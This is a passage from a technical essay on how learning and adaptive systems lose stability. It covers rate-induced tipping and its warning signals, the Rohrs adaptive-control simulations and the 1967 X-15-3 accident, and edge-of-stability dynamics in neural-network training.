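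Even when a stable state's basin includes every possible state, a system can fail to follow that stable state if it moves too fast. Ashwin and colleagues describe a system with one fast and one slow variable that always returns to its equilibrium when the input is fixed, but moves away from it when the input changes faster than a critical rate. Ritchie and Sieber mention a model of peat soil that has one stable state for each fixed air temperature. The soil reaches that state from any starting point, but fast warming sets off a sharp burst of carbon release. Wieczorek and colleagues call such tipping reversible if the system later returns. An evaluator who checked only the final state would miss the burst.

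Kiers and Jones propose a stronger condition, forward inflowing stability. It requires a region around the equilibrium at every moment, with the system moving inwards everywhere on the region's edge. Each later region must contain the earlier ones, and the last must lie inside the final equilibrium's basin of attraction. This rules out tipping to another state, however fast conditions change and however many variables the system has. Such regions are hard to find for a concrete system, except in special classes such as monotone systems, in which raising one variable never slows the growth of another.

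Even fewer guarantees apply to models that learn in discrete updates. *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Kiers, 2019) shows that forward basin stability is not enough to prevent tipping in discrete systems, even those with one variable, though forward inflowing stability is. Kiers also shows that replacing a continuous system with a discrete approximation can create or remove tipping, so a guarantee for a smooth model of training may not hold for the actual updates. Both stability conditions assume that the input eventually settles, which may never happen for a model in use.

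### Why the usual warnings can miss it

Before a bifurcation, a system often recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. The system is like a ball in a bowl that gradually becomes shallower, so the ball takes longer to roll back after each push. If small random pushes keep arriving, their effects overlap, which raises both the variance of the measurements and their autocorrelation (the similarity between one measurement and the next). For a linear system with recovery rate *θ* and noise strength *D*, the variance is *D*/*θ* and the autocorrelation between measurements taken Δ*t* apart is e^(−*θ*Δ*t*). If *θ* falls from 2 to 0.5, the variance quadruples.

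In rate-induced tipping, the bowl keeps its shape but slides sideways, and the ball rides up the wall. Ashwin and colleagues therefore saw no general reason to expect these warnings. They made an exception for cases like the steady drift in the table above, where recovery while moving slows near the critical rate. Fluctuations should grow if the speed rises gradually towards 1, but if it jumps from 0 to 1.1, there is no gradual approach to detect.

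Ritchie and Sieber tested the warnings on their S-shaped input. They set its speed at 94% of the critical value, so the system could tip only with help from noise, and about 36% of runs tipped. When the input was changing fastest, the autocorrelation had only just begun to rise and the variance had not noticeably risen. But escapes peaked about 1.5 time units later, so both indicators rose before the most likely time of tipping. They calculated the indicators from the probability distribution over all possible runs. Someone watching a single system would have to estimate them from a stretch of its record, and 1.5 time units is only three frozen recovery times.

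Results from climate models also disagree. *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) reports that variance and autocorrelation both rose before rate-induced tipping in a simple model of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the ocean currents that carry heat northwards. The rise counts as a warning only if tipping began around the assumed time, which the paper acknowledges is largely a guess. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) studies the same currents but calls these indicators ineffective for rate-induced tipping and favours neural networks that learn to predict it. Historical records may not resolve the disagreement, because researchers often choose them knowing that the system tipped, as *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) cautions.

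### The Koopman residual

In *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) look for a different sign: growing error in a simple linear prediction of the system. Koopman theory replaces a system's nonlinear motion with a linear rule for a longer list of quantities calculated from its state, such as recent past values or the outputs of a small neural network. An exact rule may need an infinite list, so in practice the analyst keeps a limited number of modes, which are patterns that each grow or decay at their own rate. The Koopman residual is the size of the difference between the resulting prediction and the actual next values.

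For rate-induced tipping, Nathaniel and colleagues add the changing input to the list. They prove a lower limit on the residual that holds if the modes capture the pull towards the equilibrium and the list contains enough information to reconstruct the lag. Apart from a correction for noise and nonlinear effects, this limit is proportional to the part of the equilibrium's movement that the modes don't represent.

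They compared the residual with variance and autocorrelation on two ecological models that tip at bifurcations and on three rate-induced cases: the standard example with noise, an oscillator, and a simple model of the Atlantic circulation. They scored each indicator by the probability that a randomly chosen tipping run ranks above a randomly chosen non-tipping run, so guessing would score 0.5. The residual that included the input scored higher than both variance and autocorrelation in all three rate-induced cases. In the oscillator, those two indicators rose whether or not the system tipped.

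These tests leave some doubt about what the residual detected, because in the standard example the input changed twice as fast in the tipping runs as in the non-tipping ones. Since the input is part of the calculation, some of the difference may come from the faster input and not from the loss of tracking. A fairer test would compare tipping and non-tipping runs with the same input. The faster setting would supply plenty of both, since Ritchie and Sieber found that about 36% of runs tip there.

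A large climate simulation comes closer to such a test because all ten of its runs followed the same emissions scenario. The Atlantic circulation weakened markedly in two runs, and in both the residual rose sharply around 2150. But two tipping runs are a very small sample, and the input, the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait, itself differed between runs. Some of the other inputs that Nathaniel and colleagues tried separated the runs less clearly.

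They also acknowledge that a rising residual is hard to interpret without non-tipping runs for comparison, and a real system usually has only one history. Tracking failure does not always raise the residual, either. In one of their examples, a linear system trails a steadily moving target while the residual stays at zero, because the linear rule predicts the lag perfectly. That lag is constant, so it is not tipping in Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau's sense. But in the learner described above, the error would grow just as predictably until it passed 0.4.

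### No demonstration yet in a learning system

All these studies draw their evidence from mathematical, climate and ecological models, along with some records of physical and biological systems. They use machine learning only to predict tipping in other systems. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) reports that a network trained only on simulated bifurcations could also predict other types of tipping. *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series modelling, describes neural networks that estimate the probability of rate-induced tipping, but states that there is no known attempt to reconstruct the dynamics of a system that tips this way. None of these studies shows a learning system losing track of its own target because the target moved too fast.

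The daily learner therefore illustrates what the mathematics allows, and its recovery limit of 0.4 is an assumption. To find out whether a real model has such a limit, an evaluator would have to move the model's target at several speeds while the model keeps learning, and record the lag and the largest error from which it recovers. An abrupt change in an agent with memory would not show that the agent has such a limit, because a bifurcation or a chance event can look the same from outside.

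## Adaptive flight control: the Rohrs simulations and the X-15 accident

The daily learner failed because its target moved, but a learning system can also fail with a fixed target if the errors it learns from push its settings in the wrong direction. Control engineers encountered this problem in adaptive flight control. The evidence includes small simulations that anyone can check and a fatal accident.

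Aircraft controls respond differently at different speeds and altitudes. A tail movement that hardly turns the aircraft in thin air can pitch it violently in dense air. An ordinary controller multiplies the signals it receives by fixed factors, called gains, to decide how far to move the control surfaces. An adaptive controller adds a second loop, which uses the remaining errors to adjust the gains while the first loop steers the aircraft from moment to moment.

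In a common version, a formula called the reference model specifies how the aircraft should respond to a command *r*. If *y* is the actual response and *y*_M the specified one, the controller computes

*u* = *k*_y *y* + *k*_r *r*,  *e* = *y* − *y*_M,
*k*_y′ = −*γye*,  *k*_r′ = −*γre*,

where *u* is the control signal, *e* the error and *γ* the adaptation rate. If the response to a positive command is too strong, *e* is positive and *k*_r falls.

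While the gains are fixed, the system is linear and standard tests of recovery apply. Once the gains change, the controller multiplies signals by gains that depend on those same signals, so its stability depends on the commands and disturbances it receives.

### Two ways to lose stability

By 1980, theorists had proved that several schemes of this kind were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew enough about the plant (the system being controlled) to rule out large lags at high frequencies. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues objected that no physical system meets this assumption. Their 1985 article of the same title reports simulations of what happens when the assumption fails.

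The simulated plant is

2/(*s* + 1) × 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229).

This is a transfer function. Replacing *s* by *jω*, where *j* is the square root of −1, shows how strongly the plant passes on a sine wave of frequency *ω* and how far the output lags behind. The first factor describes a plant that responds within about a second, and the second describes extra dynamics, about fifteen times faster, that the controller's design leaves out. Textbooks usually give the reference model as 3/(*s* + 3), which responds three times as fast as the plant. The simulations start from *k*_y = −0.65 and *k*_r = 1.14, with *γ* = 1. With fixed gains, the complete loop, including the fast dynamics, would be stable for any *k*_y between about −17.0 and 0.5.

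| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | none | no instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | unstable within about 70 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | unstable within about 560 seconds |
| 0 | constant 3 | unstable within about 1,120 seconds |

The failures at 16.1 radians per second occur because the plant's output lags its input by half a cycle at this frequency, so a correction meant to cancel an oscillation reinforces it instead. With fixed gains this does no harm, because the plant passes on very little of a signal this fast.

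Adaptation makes up for that weakness. The second loop multiplies the signal by the error and accumulates the product, and the first loop multiplies the resulting gain by the signal again. If the signal contains *c* sin *ωt* and the error is *a* sin *ωt*, their product averages *ac*/2, so the size of the gain change grows steadily as *act*/2. The control signal then contains an oscillation of size *ac*²*t*/2, which means the adaptive part has amplified the error by *c*²*t*/2, a factor with no upper limit. At the starting gains, the rest of the loop returns about 6% of a signal at 16.1 radians per second. Once the adaptive part amplifies that signal about sixteenfold, the loop multiplier passes 1 and the oscillation grows rapidly.

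Rohrs and colleagues report that the gains were still well inside the stable region of the linearised system when this happened. That region covers only small deviations at fixed gains. The growing oscillation needs a path from the signal to the gain and back to the signal, and the strength of that path depends on elapsed time and on the square of the signal's size. Freezing the gains removes the path, so testing the frozen system at every gain along the way would not have revealed the danger. At 8 radians per second, the lag at the starting gains is about 133 degrees instead of 180, and the system settled even though the command was slightly stronger.

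The disturbance at 8 radians per second caused a much slower failure, called parameter drift. Once the reference model has settled at the command of 2, the measured output is 2 + *e*. The adjustment rules become *k*_y′ = −(2 + *e*)*e* and *k*_r′ = −2*e*, and subtracting them gives

(*k*_y − *k*_r)′ = −*e*².

A square is never negative, so the difference between the gains keeps falling as long as any error remains. To keep the average output near 2, the gains must also stay close to the line *k*_r = 0.5 − *k*_y. So *k*_y falls and *k*_r rises along this line, with hardly any effect on the average output. By this calculation, a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8*t* brings *k*_y to its limit of −17.0 after about 530 seconds. The plot by Rohrs and colleagues covers about 560 seconds and ends as the instability sets in.

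The drift depends on the square of the error, so a disturbance one fifth as large takes 25 times as long to destabilise the system, or about 3.7 hours in this case. Rohrs and colleagues stress that even a very small disturbance eventually causes instability if it persists. They also simulated a plant whose neglected dynamics were slower and more prone to oscillate. A disturbance of only 0.1 destabilised that system in about the same time, because the gains didn't have to drift as far.

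An evaluator who watched only the output could mistake the drift for learning. In the run with a constant disturbance of 3, the error is 3/(1 − 2*k*_y) whenever the gain is changing slowly. The error shrinks from 1.3 at the start to about 0.09, its lowest value, just before the controller becomes unstable.

### Adaptation that is too fast, and adaptation that is slow

Ioannou and Kokotović, in *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984), distinguish five ways in which neglected dynamics and disturbances can destabilise an adaptive controller:

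- **Parameter drift** is the slow slide of the gains just described.
- **Linear instability** is the ordinary kind, in which the gains are too high for the neglected dynamics even when they stay fixed.
- **Fast-adaptation instability** occurs when the gains change too quickly for the plant to show the effect of one correction before the next arrives.
- **High-frequency instability** comes from signals fast enough to excite the neglected dynamics, as in the first simulation.
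- **Throughput instability** takes its name from throughput, a direct path from the control signal to the measured output.

A test at fixed gains is designed to find linear instability, but fast-adaptation instability can occur at gains that pass such a test easily. With a constant command of 2 and *k*_y near −0.65, the Rohrs system is stable against small deviations only if the adaptation rate *γ* is below about 1.12; the simulations used 1. At somewhat higher rates, the gains could still move along the line to a setting that is stable at that rate, but above about 4.6 no setting is stable. Both limits are inversely proportional to the square of the command, so doubling the command to 4 divides them by four. A controller can therefore be stable in gentle manoeuvres and unstable in strong ones with the same gains and adaptation rate.

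The obvious remedy is to adapt slowly. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, prove that this is not always enough. They use averaging, which replaces a slowly changing quantity's moment-to-moment fluctuations with its average trend. Suppose that one gain is off by *θ* and that this produces an error through a transfer function *H*. If the signal driving the adaptation contains sine waves of sizes *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, at frequencies *ω*₁, *ω*₂ and so on, then for a small adaptation rate *ε* the average trend is

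*θ*′ ≈ −(*ε*/2) [*a*₁² Re *H*(*jω*₁) + *a*₂² Re *H*(*jω*₂) + …] *θ*,

where Re means the real part. A frequency helps if the error lags the signal by less than a quarter of a cycle, which makes its real part positive. With more lag, up to three quarters of a cycle, it makes the gain error grow. Adaptation is stable if the helpful frequencies outweigh the harmful ones. For the Rohrs plant at its starting gains, a sine wave at 1 radian per second has weight +0.73 and one at 16.1 has weight −0.06. A single gain would therefore adapt safely if the faster wave carried less than about twelve times the energy of the slower one.

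The adaptation rate multiplies the whole expression, so reducing it slows the growth without reversing it. This is consistent with the theorem that slow variation preserves stability, because the theorem assumes that the frozen eigenvalues stay safely negative, and a gain that keeps moving in one direction can eventually push them out of that range. For their averaging result, Kokotovic and colleagues assume that the driving signal does not depend on the gains, so in adaptive control their criterion holds only near a particular path of the system.

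### Replies to Rohrs

The 1983 report concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence, "because instability can result with high probability". The 1985 article limits this conclusion to the published algorithms and raises the question of how systems in practical use differ from them. It also recommends a stable backup controller or some other safety net.

In a commentary printed with the article, Karl Johan Åström explains the same simulations another way. A constant command contains enough information to determine only one gain, but the controller adjusts two. Many pairs of gains therefore fit the data equally well, and disturbances push the gains from one pair to another. In the Rohrs example, these pairs form the line *k*_r = 0.5 − *k*_y.

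A sine-wave command determines both gains. At 8 radians per second, the plant matches the reference model exactly when *k*_y is about −5.1 and *k*_r is about 1.28, well inside the stable range. At 16.1 radians per second, a match would require *k*_y ≈ −17.0 and *k*_r ≈ 0, which is on the edge of instability. This fits Åström's condition that the command must vary slowly enough, and with enough strength to outweigh harmful signals. Åström suggests that designers who can't count on such commands monitor the signals and either add test signals or switch adaptation off when the data are uninformative.

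Rohrs and colleagues accept that informative signals can help, but call this "a delicate engineering tradeoff" because the system may then tolerate only extremely small modelling errors or disturbances. They also dispute the simpler remedy of filtering out high frequencies, and report that filtering the error only moves the dangerous command to a lower frequency. Kokotovic and colleagues are more hopeful about filters that a designer chooses knowing which frequencies are harmful.

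Other engineers changed the adjustment rule. A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a chosen threshold, so ordinary noise can't move the gains. The designer has to know how large the noise can be, and the controller no longer corrects errors below the threshold.

Leakage adds a term such as −*σk* to each gain's rate of change, which pulls the gain towards zero. In the Rohrs example with a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8*t*, a leakage rate *σ* of 0.1 would stop *k*_y near −1.0, but it would also make the average output settle about 0.07 below its target of 2.

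Projection confines the gains to a range chosen in advance. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, explain its advantage over leakage: the gains stay bounded however large the error becomes. Their 2011 proof shows that all signals then remain bounded from any starting state of the plant. It assumes that:

1. the plant is linear, does not change, and has no hidden state variables;
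2. the correct gains lie inside a known range;
3. the neglected dynamics are stable and satisfy a limit on their strength, which becomes stricter as the permitted gains become larger.

The proof does not guarantee good flying, because bounded signals can still be too large for an aircraft. The choice of range also matters. A floor of −10 for *k*_y would stop the drift in the Rohrs example well short of −17 but leave the system with almost no time-delay margin, which is the largest extra delay that a loop can tolerate. At fixed gains, this margin is about 2.8 seconds when *k*_y is −0.65 and 0.024 seconds when it is −10.

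Matsutani and colleagues also derive a guaranteed delay margin for an adapting system. They acknowledge that their condition is quite restrictive and essentially requires the plant to be stable without any controller. Many aircraft that need sophisticated controllers would not meet this condition. Ioannou and Kokotović's earlier redesign guarantees recovery only from a certain region of starting states, which grows as the neglected dynamics become faster.

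### How the X-15's gain changer worked

Years before these analyses, an adaptive controller flew on the X-15, a rocket aircraft that dropped from a B-52 bomber, climbed to the edge of space and glided back. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three X-15s. The third, the X-15-3, carried the adaptive controller, the MH-96 from Minneapolis-Honeywell.

The MH-96 used a simpler rule than the Rohrs controllers. Its designers wanted the highest gain the aircraft could tolerate at each moment, to keep the response to the stick nearly constant. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability. A filter picked out oscillations near the frequency of this oscillation. The controller raised the gain when they were smaller than a preset level and lowered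 it when they were larger. In thin air, where the control surfaces had little effect, the gain climbed automatically, without any measurement of speed or air density.

Over 65 flights, the controller had only two persistent failures that affected its performance. Pilots rated the X-15-3 about the same as the fixed-gain aircraft in most phases of flight and better in thin air, particularly during re-entry. In the NASA report, a pilot called it "vastly superior" in ballistic flight and re-entry. On the ground simulator, the controller handled changes in stability that would have made the aircraft unflyable without assistance.

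However, the gain was often too low or too high, as Thompson and Welsh describe in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. Turbulence, electrical noise and stick movements often contain vibrations at the frequency the filter selects. The gain changer could not distinguish these from the start of an instability, so it lowered the gain unnecessarily. Large, slow signals drove the electronics to their limits and hid the small oscillations, so the gain rose past the safe value.

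The aircraft remained flyable at the minimum gain, so a gain that was too low usually did little harm. Too high a gain could start a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that grew until the control surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators allowed and then continued at that level. NASA describes two earlier flights on which reaching this limit left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll. One incident began with a modest pitch command and some roll command at the same time, while the pitch gain was at its maximum.

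### The last flight of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 up for a flight to about 250,000 feet. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the aircraft left the B-52 at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

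According to Thompson and Welsh, the electrical noise repeatedly drove the gains down. This would hardly have mattered in the lower atmosphere. But the MH-96 also used the average gain to control the small rockets that steer the aircraft where there is too little air for its control surfaces to work, switching them on at the 90% gain level and off at 60%. With the gains held down, the rockets stayed off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and Adams had no cockpit indication that they were off.

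Meanwhile, a wing-rocking manoeuvre had caused the aircraft's heading to drift slowly to the right. At 10:33:05 Adams switched to manual control of the rockets. He apparently misread an instrument that had two display modes, and his corrections turned the nose further away from the direction of flight. The aircraft was flying sideways when it began to spin at about 240,000 feet. Adams reported the spin by radio at 10:34:01.

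During the spin the gain changer failed in the opposite direction. Large stick commands and fast rotation masked the oscillations that normally reduced the gains, so the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving steeply into denser air. The gains did not fall quickly enough, and at 10:34:37 a limit cycle began in pitch. The horizontal stabilisers swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and he was killed.

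The limit cycle removed whatever chance of recovery remained after the spin, though it did not start the accident. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the loads the limit cycle produced. They think Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required. They also think the flight was very likely recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when malfunctions appeared. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also emphasises how failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments combined to mislead the pilot.

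Thompson and Welsh thought that faster actuators, separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or a fully electrical control stick might each have prevented the limit cycle. They still did not absolve the adaptive controller, because it was supposed to work despite such practical limitations. They also questioned whether the aircraft had needed it, since the fixed-gain X-15s handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls Flight 3-65 the first and only fatal aerospace flight accident involving a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

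### Would a modern controller have saved it?

In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky built a computer model of the aircraft and the MH-96, described in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft then drifted in heading, departed from its planned path near the top of its climb and entered a spinning dive, and the adaptive gains went into a limit cycle. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same fault. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such controllers.

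This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. In NASA's accounts, the electrical noise lowered the gains in all three axes and kept the steering rockets off. None of them reports that a tail surface lost four fifths of its effect. The model has no steering rockets, although much of the accident took place where they mattered most. It limits how far the control surfaces can move, but the paper describes no limit on how fast they can move, and such a limit sustained the real limit cycle. Dydek and colleagues worked from a transcript of radio communications because they believed no recorded flight data were available, but Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the gains and stabiliser positions.

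The simulation also didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. That recovery preceded the limit cycle that destroyed the real aircraft, so the comparison doesn't test the new controller in the situation Adams faced in his last seconds. The new controller had been designed for losses of control effectiveness, the fault used in the test, and for ten flight conditions along the planned path. It also measured more of the aircraft's motion and had a better non-adaptive part. Dydek and colleagues don't report how that part would have performed alone, so adaptation may account for little of the improvement.

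Their result does show that a controller designed for damaged actuators can handle one severe fault that a model of the MH-96 cannot. The later *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) is more cautious about the history and examines how the controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

### Tests with the adaptation switched on

The Rohrs simulations suggest several tests that would find such faults if the gains are free to move. One is a frequency sweep, in which the tester applies sine waves at one frequency after another. At fixed gains, a sweep measures how far the loop is from ordinary instability. With adaptation running, it can also find frequencies, such as 16.1 radians per second, at which the command drives the gains themselves. The tester has to stay at each frequency long enough for the adaptive amplification *c*²*t*/2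 to grow from zero. Halving the signal's size quadruples the time needed, so a quick sweep with a weak signal would miss the dangerous frequency.

Testing with small, persistent disturbances reveals drift. In the fourth simulation, a ten-minute run would show the instability at a disturbance of 0.5, but the same plant would pass at 0.1. Recording the gains as well as the output makes shorter runs more useful, because a gain that keeps moving in one direction is visible long before the output deteriorates.

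Adding time delay to the test can give an even earlier warning. By the calculation for the fourth simulation, *k*_y reaches −10 after about 90 seconds. A tester who briefly froze the gains at that point and added 0.03 seconds of delay would find the loop unstable. At the start of the run, the loop could have tolerated almost a hundred times as much delay. Without the added delay, the system would still appear stable for another seven minutes. Repeating a fixed-gain test during a long adaptive run can therefore detect drift if the test measures the remaining margin, not just whether the loop is currently stable.

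The MH-96 needed further tests, because its gain changer depended on separating one small vibration from everything else. A test with noise near the filter's frequency would have shown the gains falling and the steering rockets switching off. A test with large simultaneous pitch and roll commands, at maximum gain, would have shown the gains failing to fall. Testing on real hardware also matters. A controller based on the same concepts had already flown in an F-101 fighter, but new problems appeared when engineers connected the MH-96 to a full-size X-15 control system on the ground. The X-15's linkages had much more slack, which delayed the drop in gain during re-entry and made the pilot's controls shake. The engineers largely cured the shaking before the first flight. The experiment whose motor later arced did not have to pass comparable tests, because management required no environmental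 testing of equipment it did not consider critical to flight. Barshi and colleagues list this as a cause of the accident.

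## Neural-network training that continues past its predicted stability limit

The MH-96 was designed to keep the X-15's control loop on the verge of oscillation. Neural-network training often reaches a similar edge without being designed to, and it usually keeps working there. Here the snapshot is wrong in the opposite direction, because the frozen system is unstable while the real one keeps making progress.

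The basic training method is gradient descent, which lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are on its training examples. Each step computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The step size, also called the learning rate, sets how far they move.

### The limit on a fixed loss

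Suppose there is one weight, *x* is its distance from the best value, and the loss is the parabola ½*cx*². The number *c* is the curvature, which is larger for a narrower valley. The gradient is *cx*, so a step of size *s* gives

*xₙ₊₁* = *xₙ* − *s* × *cxₙ* = (1 − *sc*)*xₙ*.

The error shrinks if the curvature *c* is between 0 and 2/*s*. Above 2/*s*, every step overshoots the valley floor and lands higher on the opposite wall. With *s* = 0.01, the limit is 200. The error changes sign at each step whether the curvature is 190 or 210, but at 190 it shrinks by 10% a step, while at 210 it grows by 10% a step and is over a hundred times larger after 50 steps.

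The curvature of a network's loss differs by direction, and sharpness is the largest of these curvatures. In the parabolic model, training diverges if the curvature in even one direction exceeds 2/*s*. Measuring sharpness is a snapshot test of training because it predicts what would happen if the shape of the loss around the current weights never changed.

### Training that stays at the limit

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness throughout training. They used every training example at every step, which removes the randomness of ordinary training. Their main tests covered eleven small networks trained on 5,000 images, and they also tested larger image networks and a language model.

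Sharpness usually rose until it reached 2/*s*, then stayed at or just above that value. In one run with *s* = 0.01, sharpness reached 200 and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, then began falling again, unevenly from step to step but consistently over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in a similar run, sharpness immediately rose again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

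Staying below the limit can greatly slow training. When one standard image network was trained with steps so small that they never overshot, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Keeping this network below its limit with a fixed step size would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 training steps. Training with a step size of 0.16 took 329 steps. Treating every reading above 2/*s* as a failure would therefore have made training about fifty times slower.

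The pattern is weaker in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. It is also less exact in ordinary training, where each step uses a random batch of examples and sharpness does not always settle at a predictable value.

### How oscillation lowers the curvature

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the weights don't diverge. A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, but a network's loss is more like a valley that narrows in some places and widens in others. Let *x* be the displacement along the sharpest direction and *y* the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/*s*. In simplified form, their equations are

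*xₙ₊₁* = −(1 + *syₙ*)*xₙ*,  *yₙ₊₁* = *yₙ* + *s*(*a* − ½*bxₙ*²),

where *a* measures how strongly training pushes sharpness up and *b* how strongly oscillation pushes it down. The equations produce a cycle:

1. While *x* is small, sharpness rises by *sa* at each step.
2. Once it passes 2/*s*, *y* is positive and the oscillation grows, just as the parabola predicts.
3. When *x*² exceeds 2*a*/*b*, sharpness starts to fall. High on the valley walls, the gradient has an extra part that points towards narrower ground, so a step against the gradient moves the weights to where the valley is wider.
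4. Sharpness drops below 2/*s*, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose *s* = 0.01 and sharpness tends to rise by 0.1 a step. Suppose also that the oscillation is one hundredth of its balance size, √(2*a*/*b*), when sharpness crosses 200. In the smooth approximation that Damian and colleagues analyse, sharpness climbs to about 209 over roughly 100 steps and then drops to about 191. The oscillation peaks at 3.4 times its balance size. On a parabola with sharpness fixed at 209, it would grow by 9% a step indefinitely.

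In the Rohrs simulations, the oscillation also changed the system it passed through, but the change strengthened the oscillation. Wu's linear system, like training at the edge of stability, is stable despite unstable frozen eigenvalues, but it rotates on a fixed schedule, whereas in training the deviation itself triggers the correction.

Damian and colleagues prove that their equations track the real weights for a limited number of steps, assuming that only one direction is unstable and that training keeps pushing sharpness up. They don't explain why training pushes sharpness up. In practice, several directions often reach the limit, and the motion then looks much more chaotic. If sharpness starts far above 2/*s*, the weights may also diverge before the correction takes effect. This may be why engineers can use larger steps if they increase the step size gradually at the start. Zhu, Wang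 and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, rigorously analyze a simple function that behaves in the same way and explain why its sharpness ends just below 2/*s*.

### Averaging out the oscillation

The exact path of the weights is hard to predict when several directions oscillate at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predict its average over time instead. For one unstable direction, the averaged weights *w* follow

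*w*′ = −*s*(∇*L* + ½*σ*²∇*S*).

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, ∇*S* is the gradient of the sharpness, and *σ*² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Only one value of *σ*² keeps sharpness at 2/*s* while training pushes it up, so we can calculate the oscillation's size without following each swing. The resulting smooth path is called a central flow.

The loss along the central flow never rises. The measured loss is higher by about *σ*²/*s* on average, because the real weights are up on the valley walls, and it fluctuates as the oscillations grow and shrink. In tests on six types of small network, the central flow generally stayed close to the real weights and predicted both the smoothed loss and the size of the oscillations.

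The method also applies to some adaptive optimisers, which adjust their own step sizes during training. One of them, RMSProp, keeps a running average *v* of recent squared gradients and divides each step by √*v*. Oscillation makes the gradients larger, which raises *v* and shortens the steps, so RMSProp has a second way of returning to stability. In a simplified version with one step size for all weights, the effective step *s*/√*v* settles on average at 2 divided by the current sharpness, which is the largest stable step at that sharpness.

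At the edge of stability, a higher learning rate in this simplified version pushes the weights more strongly towards flatter regions, rather than directly lengthening the steps. This often slows training at first but allows longer steps later, so someone who compared two learning rates over a short run could pick the one that is slower over a full run.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation is informal and does not cover random batches or momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next. The central flow also becomes less accurate as the learning rate rises. At very high rates, real training sometimes starts out stable and then diverges partway through. The central flow never does this, so engineers cannot use it to determine how high a rate is safe.

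### Runs that spike or go too far

Large training runs sometimes have loss spikes, sudden increases in the loss that are much bigger than its usual fluctuations. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces many of them to a delay in Adam, a widely used optimiser that combines RMSProp's scaling with momentum.

The spikes also appeared on the fixed parabola ½*x*², where ordinary gradient descent is stable for any step size below 2. Adam's loss spiked even with the step size set much lower. As the gradients shrank, so did *v*, Adam's running average of squared gradients, and the effective step grew until it reached about 38. The theory predicts this limit because the usual momentum setting of 0.9 raises the ordinary limit of 2 by a factor of (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19.

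Past this limit the gradients grow again, which should raise *v* and shorten the steps. But at each step *v* moves only 1% of the way towards the newest squared gradient in this experiment, and 0.1% at Adam's default setting. *v* keeps falling as long as the squared gradients are smaller than it, so the steps keep getting longer even though the oscillation is already growing. Bai and colleagues found that brief breaches of the limit cause ordinary oscillation and sustained ones cause spikes. Making *v* respond faster reduced the spikes.

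The predicted limit assumes that *v* is constant, on the grounds that it changes slowly. At the default settings, *v* averages over roughly 1,000 steps and momentum over about 10. The remedy is to make *v* respond faster, but this narrows the gap and makes the assumption less accurate.

Sharpness can also stay far above the limit without an obvious collapse. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints (saved model states) from over 100 training runs of language models with up to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they froze the local shape of the loss and simulated further training on it.

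The first result was that the frozen model always diverged eventually, because the frozen loss consistently had some directions of negative curvature, where it bends downwards like the top of a hill. In such a direction, the factor 1 − *sc* is greater than 1 for any positive step size. The real training runs remained stable, so this prediction could not help distinguish good runs from bad ones.

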